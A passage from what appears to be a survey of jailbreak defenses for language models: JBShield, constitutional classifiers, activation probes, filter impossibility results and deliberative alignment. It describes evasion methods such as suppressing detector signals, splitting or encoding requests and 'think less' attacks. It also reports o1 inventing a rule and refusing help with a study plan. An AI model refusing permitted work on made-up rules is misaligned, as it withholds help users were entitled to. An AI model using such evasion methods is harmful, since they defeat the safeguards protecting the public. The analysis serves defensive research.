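JBShield, a later defense, checks a model's internal states for two signals, one for a harmful subject and one for a jailbreak attempt, and flags a prompt only if both are strong. The JBShield paper reports a 0% success rate for an adaptive version of GCG, but it does not describe that attack in detail, and the attack's code was not released.

In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) designed their own attacks, with full access to Llama-3-8B and the defense and 600 search steps for each of 100 HarmBench requests. An attack that only weakened the model's tendency to refuse succeeded at most 6.1% of the time, because JBShield caught nearly all the prompts. When the attack also suppressed the signal for a harmful subject, the success rate averaged 46.2% across five configurations, with a high of 53.4%.

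The jailbreak signal stayed strong in every successful attack, but the detector required both signals and the attacker had eliminated the other. The 53.4% excludes 12 requests for which the search found no usable suffix, so the attack succeeded on about 47 of the 100 requests. Against a fuller version of JBShield, which also alters the model's internal states, the success rate was at most 30.7%.

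JBShield's developers originally evaluated it with a test they called adaptive. As with many of the image defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke, the developers' own adaptive test did not establish that the defense was robust.

Derya and Sunar then proposed a replacement that measures the refusal signal at several layers and tokens and flags any prompt with an unusual pattern. When they attacked it with full knowledge of its design, their best attempt succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computation. Like JBShield's developers, they tested their own defense with their own attack, but they also reported how much computation the attack needed.

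### What it costs to break a defense

In computer security, the work factor is a standard measure of the effort an attacker needs to break a system. A safe that takes a week to drill open is still worth buying. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to language models in *Risk Under Pressure*. Suppose one model complies with a harmful request on the first attempt and another complies on the tenth. If an evaluation allows ten attempts, the attack success rate is 100% for both, although the second model took ten times as much effort to break. Ehghaghi and colleagues believe defenders should aim to make attacks take too much effort for realistic attackers, rather than aim for perfect robustness.

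By this standard, a result of 100% against circuit breakers is incomplete. The published rates allow a rough estimate of the missing part. If each run of an attack succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, an attacker needs 1/p runs on average. Dividing the success rate without circuit breakers by the rate with them then shows how much more work the defense causes:

| Attack | Without circuit breakers | With circuit breakers | Increase in runs needed |
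|---|---|---|---|
| Original ten conditions, Llama-3 | 38.1% | 3.8% | 10 times |
| GCG with the new objective, Llama-3 | 73% | 23% | 3.2 times |
| PEZ, Gemma 2 | 57.1% | 22.2% | 2.6 times |
| Embedding attack, Llama 3.1 | 93.8% | 65.6% | 1.4 times |
| Crescendo, Llama-3 | 64.2% | 54.2% | 1.2 times |
| Embedding attack, Gemma 2 | 95.3% | 93.7% | 1.02 times |

These multiples are only illustrative, because some requests are much harder than others and may never succeed, however many times the attacker tries. They do suggest why people could judge the same defense so differently. With the defense in place, stock attacks took about ten times as much work, while attacks through multi-turn conversation took about a fifth more.

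An attacker will choose whichever method takes the least computation. Ehghaghi and colleagues counted the arithmetic operations that different attacks needed to reach a 50% success rate on open models, though they did not test circuit breakers. On Qwen2.5-7B, a small chat model, GCG needed about 400 trillion operations and ready-made jailbreak templates needed 23 trillion. Going from a model with 0.5 billion parameters to one with 7 billion multiplied the operations needed by 20 for GCG, but by only 2.8 for the templates. A defense that increases the computation GCG needs may therefore have no effect on an attacker who can use templates instead.

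Safety training can make a model more expensive to break with one attack and less expensive with another. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had received extra reinforcement learning for safety. The safety-trained version was about 40% more expensive to break with PAIR, in which a second model rewrites the prompt, and about 15% more expensive with templates. But GCG reached a 50% success rate within ten steps only on the safety-trained version. Costs also differed by up to five times between kinds of harm on a single model, so an average can hide a kind of harm that is much easier to elicit.

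The attacks took little compute in absolute terms. Running GCG on 200 requests took three to ten hours on one GPU, or one to three minutes per request. The faster attacks took less than 20 seconds per request. Even if these took ten times as long, almost any attacker could still run them.

Nasr and colleagues anticipate the argument that a defense is secure if breaking it takes enough computation. They accept that many real systems are secure only because breaking them would take more computation than anyone has, but they don't consider a defense secure in the same sense if it can be broken with a few days of GPU time. That standard is right for a determined attacker with money, but too strict for the larger number of people who would give up after a few refusals. Nasr and colleagues make the same allowance when they call filters useful against opportunists.

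Much depends on whether each attacker has to do the full work of finding a jailbreak. GCG's suffix and the 160 prompts in Nasr and colleagues' study served one request at a time, so the next request required another search. But if someone spends three hours finding a universal jailbreak and posts it online, others can copy it without repeating that work. The operator of a hosted model can patch the jailbreak and may notice an account that sends 160 variations of the same request, but can do neither once the attacker has downloaded the model.

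## Separate classifiers: design, measurements and failures

An operator that hosts a model can put other software between the model and its customers, and update it without retraining the model. Anthropic took this approach to keep people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) described the first version. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026) described a later version that needs much less compute.

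Sharma and colleagues aimed to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question, rather than every harmful answer. They reasoned that a novice making a weapon needs accurate answers to a long series of questions and can't tell which answers are wrong, so a jailbreak that works only occasionally is of little use. Suppose the process has ten steps and the attacker gets a detailed answer to each one 60% of the time, the rate the researchers took from their most successful tester. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. That assumption favors the defender, because a jailbreak that works on one chemistry question will probably work on the next.

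### Rules, training data and two classifiers

Constitutional classifiers are named for their constitution, a list of plain-language rules about what they should allow and block. The chemical-weapons rules allow questions about common medications and high-school chemistry, but not about purifying restricted chemicals or producing them in bulk. A bakery's rules might allow questions about which loaves contain rye and forbid anything about the recipe.

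A language model without refusal training writes requests that fall under each rule, along with harmful and harmless answers. Automated steps then translate and paraphrase these examples or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and a model generates further attacks. Contractors supply ordinary harmless requests. If a new danger appears, the developer can edit the rules and generate new examples.

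Sharma and colleagues consider it essential to list permitted subjects as well as forbidden ones, because this limits over-refusal, a problem with representation rerouting (RR).

The first system used two fine-tuned language models as classifiers. The input classifier read the user's prompt and was also trained to block prompts that tried to set up a code for the answer. The output classifier read only the answer, and after every token it estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, the software stopped the answer. Users could read the answer as the model wrote it, but the software couldn't take back text they had already seen.

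Because a stop is final, training gradually shifts from evaluating each estimate separately to evaluating the highest estimate so far. If the estimates on a harmless answer are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, the highest so far is 0.1, then 0.7, then 0.7 again, so the false alarm at the second token still counts against the classifier at the third. Training doesn't start this way because using the highest estimate corrects only the highest-scoring token, which makes early training unstable.

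### What the first tests measured

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with rewards of up to $15,000. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). They looked for a single strategy that would get answers to ten CBRN questions. An answer counted if it scored at least half as well as an unguarded model's answer on a checklist of relevant details.

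None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions. One seemed to, but only because a software fault let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged the response. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a commercial product, and refusing that often would by itself have stopped many attacks.

The researchers then trained smaller classifiers with rules that covered only chemical weapons. These cut the success rate of machine-generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, which Anthropic described as not statistically significant when it announced the system. The thousands of hours of testing were therefore done on a different system from the one with the low refusal rate. Classifiers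 that combined the improved methods with the original, broader CBRN rules had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%.

Sharma and colleagues also reran a sample of the testers' prompts with parts of the defense removed. A model without refusal training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, and refusal training lowered this only to 14%. Adding the input classifier lowered it to 2%, and adding the output classifier lowered it to 0.5%. The classifiers therefore accounted for most of the reduction, but the comparison puts refusal training at a disadvantage because the testers had often reworded their requests to sound innocent. This rewording probably also explains why the model without refusal training gave harmful answers to only 16% of the prompts.

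In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to make a model guarded by classifiers answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days, and Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, which no real attacker would know so easily. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas an operator would normally respond to attacks.

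### Reading the answer together with the question

Further testing revealed a weakness in classifying prompts and responses separately. Some attackers scattered pieces of a forbidden request through harmless-looking text and had the model reassemble it. Others got the model to use innocent names for dangerous things, so the response made sense only when read with the prompt. If a customer persuades the bakery's assistant to call rye flour "sand", the output classifier receives only a strange text about sand and water, which breaks no rule.

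Such disguises can also make the answers worse. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Under two such attacks, its score fell to 32.3% and 49%. The gap between these two scores suggests that an attacker could find a disguise that does less damage, so *Constitutional Classifiers++* does not treat the loss of ability as a defense.

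The remedy was an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the conversation that led to it. It checks the prompt first, then keeps checking as the model writes the answer. An attacker who gets the model to answer in code now has to hide the meaning from a classifier that has also seen the key. The researchers' input classifier worked well in this role without changes, so they didn't need a new training method. But it was larger than the output classifier it replaced, so the safeguards cost 50% more to run.

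In a new round of attacks, testers found 13 serious weaknesses in the older design over 695,000 queries, and 2 in the exchange classifier over 226,000. At the older design's rate, 226,000 queries would have exposed about four. A weakness counted as serious if one attack got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. Four attacks on the older design got such answers to all eight, and testers estimated that these attacks took an average of 27 hours to develop. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, after 100 hours.

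### What a cascade costs

Running a large classifier on every exchange is wasteful when almost all of them are harmless. In a cascade, a cheap classifier screens everything and passes only suspicious cases to a costlier one. Because a flag from the first stage leads to a second look and not to a refusal, the first stage can be oversensitive without annoying anyone. The cost per exchange is

Total cost = C₁ + f · C₂

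where C₁ and C₂ are the costs of the two stages and f is the share of traffic that reaches the second.

In the first cascade in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the first-stage model used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. The cascade therefore used about 43% (1/3 + 0.1) of the compute needed to run the second stage on all traffic. The first stage accounted for 77% of the cascade's compute, so the researchers needed to make that stage more efficient, since improving the second stage's efficiency would have saved very little.

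*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of reusing the answering model's own computation to detect requests about biological weapons. Retraining only the last layer of a copy of the model gave slightly better detection than a separate classifier that used about 25% as much computation as the model itself. A linear probe on the model's internal states did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the model's size, with almost no extra computation. Either method could serve as the first stage of a two-stage system and reduce total computation more than tenfold without a significant loss of accuracy.

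Cunningham and colleagues tested only on stored attacks. They also pointed out a danger specific to cascades, where an attacker who gets the weak first stage to classify a prompt as harmless with high confidence can keep it from reaching the strong second stage.

The final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses a linear probe as its first stage, which sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. For a model with 27 billion parameters, a probe that reads every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate model with only 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. The first stage's compute, C₁, is therefore close to zero, and the total is about 0.055 of the compute needed to run the second stage on all traffic. The whole system uses about one eighth as much compute as the first cascade.

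The final system's advertised saving of about 40-fold is relative to a single exchange classifier. Newer models and better engineering account for a factor of about three, the first cascade for about two, and the probe for about eight.

### A probe that watches the whole answer

The probe applies the central idea of circuit breakers by monitoring the answering model's internal states throughout the answer. Unlike RR, it leaves the model unchanged.

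Cunningham and colleagues preferred a separate classifier because building the defense into the model, as Zou and colleagues had done, risks side effects on the model's other abilities, makes the defense harder to patch, and complicates an already complicated training process. Fabien Roger, who worked on the Cunningham study, had argued in 2024 that probes should be compared with circuit breakers.

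At token t, the probe computes a weighted sum

z_t = v · h_t + b

where h_t joins the states from all the layers into one long vector, v holds the learned weights and b is a constant. A high score means that the probe considers the exchange harmful. Reading all the layers worked best, with an attack success rate of about 1.4% on stored attacks.

Two changes to the training mattered a great deal. The first was to smooth the scores by averaging them over the last 16 tokens, so that a single odd token would not end an answer. If 15 tokens score −2 and one scores 8, the average is −1.4 and the answer continues, whereas 16 tokens that each score 3 still average 3. Much shorter or longer windows worked less well. In use, the system keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

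The second change deals with a problem in the labels. Each training example has one label for the entire exchange, but the probe has to give a score at every token. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless chemistry question and only one of them goes on to discuss weapons. Ordinary training would pull the score on the shared opening in both directions, and the probe would end up calling a harmless question 50% likely to be harmful. The researchers instead gave each token's error a weight that depends on the smoothed score s_t:

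Weight of token t = exp(s_t/τ) / sum of exp(s/τ) over all tokens

With τ = 1, the paper's setting, smoothed scores of −2, 0 and 3 get weights of about 1%, 5% and 95%. In a harmful conversation, tokens that the probe scores as harmless get almost no weight, so training does not force it to raise its scores for the opening. In a harmless conversation, nearly all the weight goes to the highest-scoring false alarm, which is the one most likely to interrupt a user.

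Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a plain-language account of the system, argues that internal states are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than a model's final output. That may be true when the attacker is an ordinary customer, who can see neither the states nor the probe's score. But Bailey and colleagues evaded similar probes when they had access to the weights. Anthropic's testers attacked the complete system, so their results can't show how hard the probe alone was to fool.

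### Why the probe and the external classifier make different mistakes

The second stage is a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. For the exchanges that reach it, the system combines both scores:

Final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe scores an exchange −1 and the classifier scores it 3, the combined score is 0.8. With a threshold of zero, the system would block the exchange, even though the probe alone would have let it through. The classifier runs only if the probe's score is high enough to send the exchange to the second stage, so the probe has to pass on far more exchanges than the system will block. It passes on about 110 for every one the system blocks.

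Combining two classifiers helps only if they fail on different inputs. Anthropic's researchers compared the probe with two external classifiers on about 7,000 stored attacks, with each tuned to refuse 0.1% of WildChat requests. The two external classifiers ranked the attacks more similarly to each other than either did to the probe. Adding the probe to the Haiku-based classifier reduced successful attacks much more than adding a second external classifier did.

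All three were trained on the same kind of data, so the difference must come mainly from their inputs. The external classifiers are language models that process the text themselves, while the probe relies on the answering model's internal representation of it. A small external model might fail to decode a coded request that the larger answering model can decode. In other cases, the answering model may treat a request as harmless because of the surrounding story, while an external classifier trained to detect harmful requests will catch it. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers measured only the disagreement, not its cause.

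The probe also had a weakness of its own, since it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did.

### Two sets of headline figures

Different versions of *Constitutional Classifiers++* give different results because they describe different systems. One conference abstract describes the first cascade, which has no probe, and reports a 5.4-fold saving, a refusal rate of 0.036% and more than 560,000 test queries. The preprint and the published proceedings describe the final system, which has the probe, and report a 40-fold saving, a refusal rate of 0.05% and more than 1,700 hours of testing.

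This table compares the four designs. Cost is relative to the older pair of separate input and output classifiers.

| Design | Cost | Serious weaknesses found | Weaknesses per million queries | Refusals per 100 million exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 18.7 | 73,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 | 38,000 |
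| Cascade without a probe | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 36,000 |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 50,000 |

The final system refuses 0.05% of exchanges, about a third less than the older design, which refused 0.073% when Anthropic's researchers rebuilt it for the new study and measured it on real traffic. Anthropic emphasizes an 87% drop from 0.38%, but Sharma and colleagues measured the 0.38% on a small sample of conversations, using an earlier set of classifiers.

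The final system also refuses about 14,000 more exchanges per 100 million than the cascade without a probe. This fits the probe's tendency to flag harmless science, although the two measurements covered different periods and probably different traffic. The figure for the final system comes from a December 2025 trial in which it scored traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 alongside the live service.

These rates include every refusal, justified or not, and are averaged across all users. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers increased refusals more noticeably on chemistry questions, so a chemistry student would be refused far more often than the average of once in 2,000 exchanges.

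The final system's added compute of about 1% isn't directly comparable to the first system's 23.7%. Anthropic calculated the 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4, while the 23.7% was relative to the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The same classifier adds a smaller percentage to a model that uses more compute. In the table, which avoids this problem, the final system uses about one twenty-ninth as much compute as the older design.

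The evidence on robustness is weaker than the evidence on cost. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious weakness, which took 30 hours to develop. None of their attacks got answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. But at the older design's rate, testers would be expected to find only 3.7 serious weaknesses in 198,000 queries, and they would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The final system is probably better than the older design. The expected number at the rate of the cascade without a probe is 1.7, so finding one weakness doesn't show that the final system is better than that cascade. The researchers had also replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards between rounds.

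A reward program may not attract the strongest attackers either. Nobody in the program found a universal jailbreak of the cascade that had no probe, but expert testers outside it did, with considerable effort and automated tools. *Constitutional Classifiers++* mentions their result only in a footnote, and the conference abstract about the same cascade omits it.

### Probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes similar work at Google DeepMind on probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. This subject is harder because such requests can closely resemble the everyday questions of programmers and security engineers. The probes read only the user's input.

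The main difficulty was detecting attacks in long prompts. Google DeepMind's researchers wanted to train on short prompts, because training on prompts of up to a million tokens cost 22 times as much. But a standard linear probe averages its scores over the whole prompt. If 500 harmful tokens score 5 and the other 899,500 score −1, the average is still about −1. In tests, this probe missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of long ones.

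Taking the highest score instead of the average creates the opposite problem of false alarms, because a very long prompt offers many chances for one. One probe of this type missed none of the long attacks but flagged 44% of long harmless prompts. The researchers chose a compromise that computes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens, with more weight on the more relevant tokens, and takes the highest result. It missed 3.0% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts, although it was trained only on short prompts. Anthropic's running average addresses the same problem.

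The researchers also combined the probe with a language model, though slightly differently from Anthropic. They used the probe's classification when its score was very low or very high, and the language model's for scores in between. When 8% of inputs went to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the pair had a lower error than either had alone. A cascade of this kind could outperform Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were too wide to be certain of the exact ranking.

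The overall error figures overstate the protection because they count a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The chosen probe's error was 2.64%, but it missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of harmful requests that another model had rewritten as part of a story. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used alone as a classifier, missed 14% and 21% of these, respectively. Google DeepMind has put probes into versions of Gemini that the public uses, but its researchers state that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

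Probes also need more maintenance than external classifiers. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that a probe depends on how one version of a model represents text. Developers often compress or fine-tune a model after release, and either change could make the probe unreliable without a visible error. An external classifier takes only text as input, so a developer can more easily reuse it with the next model.

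### Later failures and further layers

The UK government's AI Security Institute has since reported, in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, that an automated attack produced universal jailbreaks of both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5.

The attack took months of research, and Anthropic had designed its classifiers mainly to stop less skilled people. The accounts used against OpenAI's classifier were exempt from bans. An ordinary customer who triggered as many alarms would probably have lost access. Both companies have added countermeasures. The institute doubts that better classifiers alone can solve the problem and recommends that operators look for suspicious patterns across many exchanges instead of judging each one separately.

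Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 prompted US export controls, and that a new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure applies only to this one known technique. The episode illustrates the practical advantage of a separate classifier, which is that a developer can add it to a finished model.

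Anthropic has also added a layer to detect misuse after the fact, which Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*. After each response, Claude receives a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation and writes only a few more words. With Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the most serious ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

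A rate of 1% would mean a million false alarms per 100 million harmless conversations, which is far too many for automatic blocking but may be acceptable for choosing what to investigate. The 78% figure measures agreement with another classifier, so it doesn't account for harm that both missed. According to Zhang and colleagues, self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse since June 2026 that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. However, a story that gets the model to help may also lead it to rate the conversation as harmless.

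### Limits that better training can't remove

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that some filters must fail regardless of training. Their main theorem relies on time-lock puzzles, which are sealed messages that take little effort to create but a fixed amount of computation to open. An attacker could hide a harmful request in such a puzzle inside an innocent-looking prompt. A powerful model can open the puzzle and follow the instructions, but a filter with much less computing time can't. If secure puzzles of this kind exist, the filter also can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one, so it could stop the attack only by blocking harmless prompts too.

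The theorem applies to prompt filters that use much less compute than the model they protect, which are the most attractive kind. It shows that for some models, no such filter works. Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their proof behaves in a contrived way, so Claude and Gemini may not be vulnerable in the same way. Still, the attacks that led Anthropic to adopt exchange classifiers exploited a milder form of the same imbalance between filter and model, since the model put together a request that the input classifier had not recognized when it was split into pieces.

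A classifier that also reads the answer has a better chance of catching harmful material, because the model must eventually write it. Ball and colleagues prove a second theorem, on the limits of output filters, which holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model. But the theorem requires that the harm be difficult to recognize, as in their example of a business plan that saves money by subtly steering a company away from certain kinds of clients. Instructions for making a nerve agent are much easier to identify, unless the model encodes them.

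Ball and colleagues conclude that safety can't come entirely from filters without access to a model's architecture and weights. A probe has some of that access because it reads the model's internal states. If a model must unseal a request before it can obey, those states should at some point contain the unsealed request, and a probe could read it there without having to unseal it again. The theorems don't rule this out, but they don't guarantee that the request would appear in a form a weighted sum could detect.

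## Training models to reason about safety rules

Unlike a weaker filter, the answering model has to work out what a disguised request means before it can fulfil it. Reasoning-based safety training uses this by teaching the model to write out what the user seems to want, and whether the developer's rules allow it, before it answers.

OpenAI introduced the best-known version, deliberative alignment, in December 2024 and used it on its o-series reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before each answer. *Deliberative alignment* (2024) attributes the failures of earlier safety training partly to models having to answer immediately, without thinking through borderline cases, and having to infer the rules from many labelled examples. Even methods that started from written principles, such as Anthropic's Constitutional AI, used the principles only to label training data, so the trained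 model never saw the text of the rules.

### From written rules to trained behavior

Suppose the bakery's rules let its assistant discuss ingredients and allergies but not quantities, timings or steps. A customer asks for the rye recipe in a simple letter cipher and tells the assistant not to print the decoded text.

OpenAI starts with a reasoning model it has trained to be helpful without using any safety data. It puts the relevant rules into the system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's message, and has the model reason and answer. In this example, the model would decode the message, find the rule about quantities and steps, conclude that the customer wants something forbidden, and decline.

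Next, another model acts as a judge, scoring the samples against the rules, and OpenAI keeps only those with high scores. It would discard a sample that decoded the message correctly but then revealed the baking time.

OpenAI then fine-tunes the model on the remaining samples, with the rules removed from the prompt. The input is just the coded message, and the target is the reasoning followed by the refusal. Since the model can no longer copy the rules, it has to learn them to reproduce the reasoning.

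The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model answers further requests, and the judge, which is given the rules, scores the answers. Training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. No stage requires human-written example answers.

One version of the method is designed to stop models from deceiving their developers. Its reinforcement stage rewards the model only for what it does, not for its reasoning. The talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?* gives the reason: a model rewarded for good-looking reasoning might learn to fool the grader.

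In OpenAI's own example, a user sent o1 an encoded request for a payment method that the police couldn't trace. The model decoded it, noted in its reasoning that the user was trying to trick it, and refused. This is a single example that OpenAI chose, so it doesn't show how often the model refuses such requests.

### The first results

OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on over-refusal (XSTest) and jailbreak resistance (StrongREJECT). None of the other models matched o1 on both.

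The StrongREJECT score was demanding. For each harmful request, it averages the safety of the answers under the most damaging 10% of jailbreaks, which here means the worst three or four of 35. A model that resisted 31 jailbreaks and gave in completely to the other four would score zero, although its average across all 35 would be 89%.

In its system card for o1, OpenAI (2024) gave figures for other tests, shown here in percent:

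| | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult requests, safe answers | 71.3 | 92 |
| Toxic WildChat conversations, safe answers | 94.5 | 98 |
| XSTest, harmless requests answered | 92.4 | 94 |
| Harmful requests with images, safe answers | 99 | 96 |
| Harmless requests with images, answered | 48 | 96 |

The gain on difficult requests is large, but the gain on XSTest would amount to only four of its 250 prompts, and an earlier version, o1-preview, had done better than either model, at 97.6%. GPT-4o and o1 also differ in much more than their safety training, so the table can't show how much deliberative alignment contributed. The image results do suggest that reasoning helps a model recognize harmless requests. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* reports that GPT-4.5, a later model that doesn't use a chain of thought, answered only 31% of the harmless requests in the image test.

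Reasoning about rules also produced a kind of over-refusal in which the model made up a rule and then followed it. When a user asked o1 for help with a study plan for a university application, its reasoning went from universities' warnings about AI to the idea that helping would be academic "doping", and it refused. OpenAI used another model to check about 102,000 of o1's chains of thought for signs of deception, and 91 of them, under 0.1%, were flagged as cases of this general type. Because the search was for deception, it may have missed invented rules that led to an open refusal.

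Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, thought the method worked well against jailbreaks but noted that the ones tested were designed for models without this training. He expected new ones aimed at o1's chain of thought. Such attacks soon appeared. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) cites one by Kuo, Zhang and colleagues that hijacked the safety reasoning of o1, o3, DeepSeek-R1 and a Gemini model. The launch results, like the original results for circuit breakers, came from fixed tests. Scores on fixed tests also quickly neared the maximum. In April 2025, OpenAI reported StrongREJECT scores of 96% or 97% for o1, o3 and o4-mini, which leaves little room to tell them apart.

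### Does more reasoning time help?

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested whether more reasoning protects a model better. They ran o1-preview and o1-mini with different amounts of reasoning and did not train either model against the attacks.

Most of the tasks had a clear right answer. In one, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore any text between two tags. The attacker controlled that text and tried to make the model answer 42, add 1 to the correct answer or multiply it by 7. One attack filled the space with examples of the wrong behavior. Longer attacks worked more often, but at any given length the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned more. With more reasoning, instructions hidden in a web page also stopped working in most settings. Reasoning helped on nearly all the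 arithmetic tasks even against embedding attacks, although an attacker who could add enough unrestricted vectors soon succeeded almost every time.

Attack success did not always fall steadily as models reasoned more. With very little reasoning, o1-mini sometimes couldn't follow the attacker's instruction to multiply by 7, so a little more reasoning helped the attacker.

The arithmetic results show that reasoning helps a model keep to a clear instruction, but the results for harmful requests were mixed. Across 35 known jailbreaks and 60 requests from StrongREJECT, more reasoning almost always made the models safer. But when another language model could rewrite each request freely, with up to 25 attempts, more reasoning made little difference. The attacker needed only a few attempts no matter how much the models reasoned.

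Zaremba and colleagues found that the attacker usually began by removing any sign of bad intent. In a simpler test, they put requests into the past tense, asking how people used to plagiarize instead of how to do it. The grader counted the model's general account of copying and poor paraphrasing as harmful help, but the researchers saw nothing illegal in it. They blame a mismatch between the grader and the model's rules more than any weakness in the model, which they compare to a judge who has more time to apply a law but can't rewrite it.

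That explanation is fair for the plagiarism answer. It is less reassuring for subjects where the same facts would help both a student and an attacker, because a model could apply its rules perfectly and still give the attacker what they need.

Zaremba and colleagues also had 40 people attack o1-preview. The testers, who didn't know how much the model was reasoning, collected 20 successful prompts at each of five reasoning levels. The researchers then tried those prompts at the other levels.

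| | Level 1 (least reasoning) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (most reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The highest level roughly doubled the work of finding a jailbreak, which is useful but not prohibitive. Each level had 20 successes, too few for the small differences between the middle levels to mean much.

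A "think less" attack gets the model to skip most of its reasoning. It made o1-mini much more vulnerable, though o1-preview mostly resisted. Operators can watch for unusually short reasoning. At every reasoning setting but the lowest, however, attacks also succeeded more often on the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than on typical ones. Zaremba and colleagues think the model gets stuck in unproductive loops, and call an attack that causes this "nerd sniping". A higher reasoning setting therefore improves robustness on average, but a long chain of thought doesn't ensure that the model will resist an attack in any one conversation.

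### From refusing to safe completion

The original version of deliberative alignment taught the model to choose between complying and refusing. That choice depends heavily on what the user seems to intend, and users can disguise their intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from o3, which OpenAI had trained this way. o3 answered in full when asked in neutral technical language for the specifications of a circuit to ignite fireworks, but refused when asked for the same facts more bluntly.

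For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI kept the reasoning about rules but changed what it rewarded. Under the new method, called safe completion, graders judge the content of the answer instead of whether the model correctly refused. The fine-tuning examples show three kinds of response: a full answer, a high-level answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests an alternative. If a customer asks why the bakery's rye is so dense, the assistant can explain that rye forms little gluten without giving the recipe.

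In the reinforcement stage, one grader scores safety and another scores helpfulness, each from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

Reward = helpfulness × safety

A fully detailed answer to a dangerous question might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so it earns no reward. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A safe overview with a helpfulness of 0.6 earns 0.6, so the model learns to prefer it. But multiplying the scores doesn't strictly enforce the rules. An answer that mildly violates them, with a helpfulness of 0.9 and a safety score of 0.7, would earn 0.63, more than the safe overview. How well the method works therefore depends on how harshly the safety grader marks borderline answers.

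OpenAI also had to rewrite its rules. Under the old rules on crime, the model had to refuse anything that came too close to asking for advice on wrongdoing. It now has to judge whether its answer would make a harmful act materially easier. For example, it may describe in broad terms how car thieves work, but may not give a procedure. If the user states a harmful purpose, it should refuse even the overview.

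Yuan and colleagues tested the change by training two models similar to o4-mini that differed only in whether their safety training rewarded refusals or safe completions. They gave both models about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The model rewarded for safe completions was safer on ambiguous requests and about equally safe on the rest, except that it was slightly less safe on openly malicious requests about crime. Because this experiment changed only one thing, it is better evidence than the comparison of o1 with GPT-4o.

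Helpfulness rose most on malicious requests, by more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of that gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal 1 point and a refusal with safety information 2. The human ratings are more persuasive. Reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's rules compared the two models' answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal behavior. They judged 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful 53% of the time, and the other model's 30% of the time.

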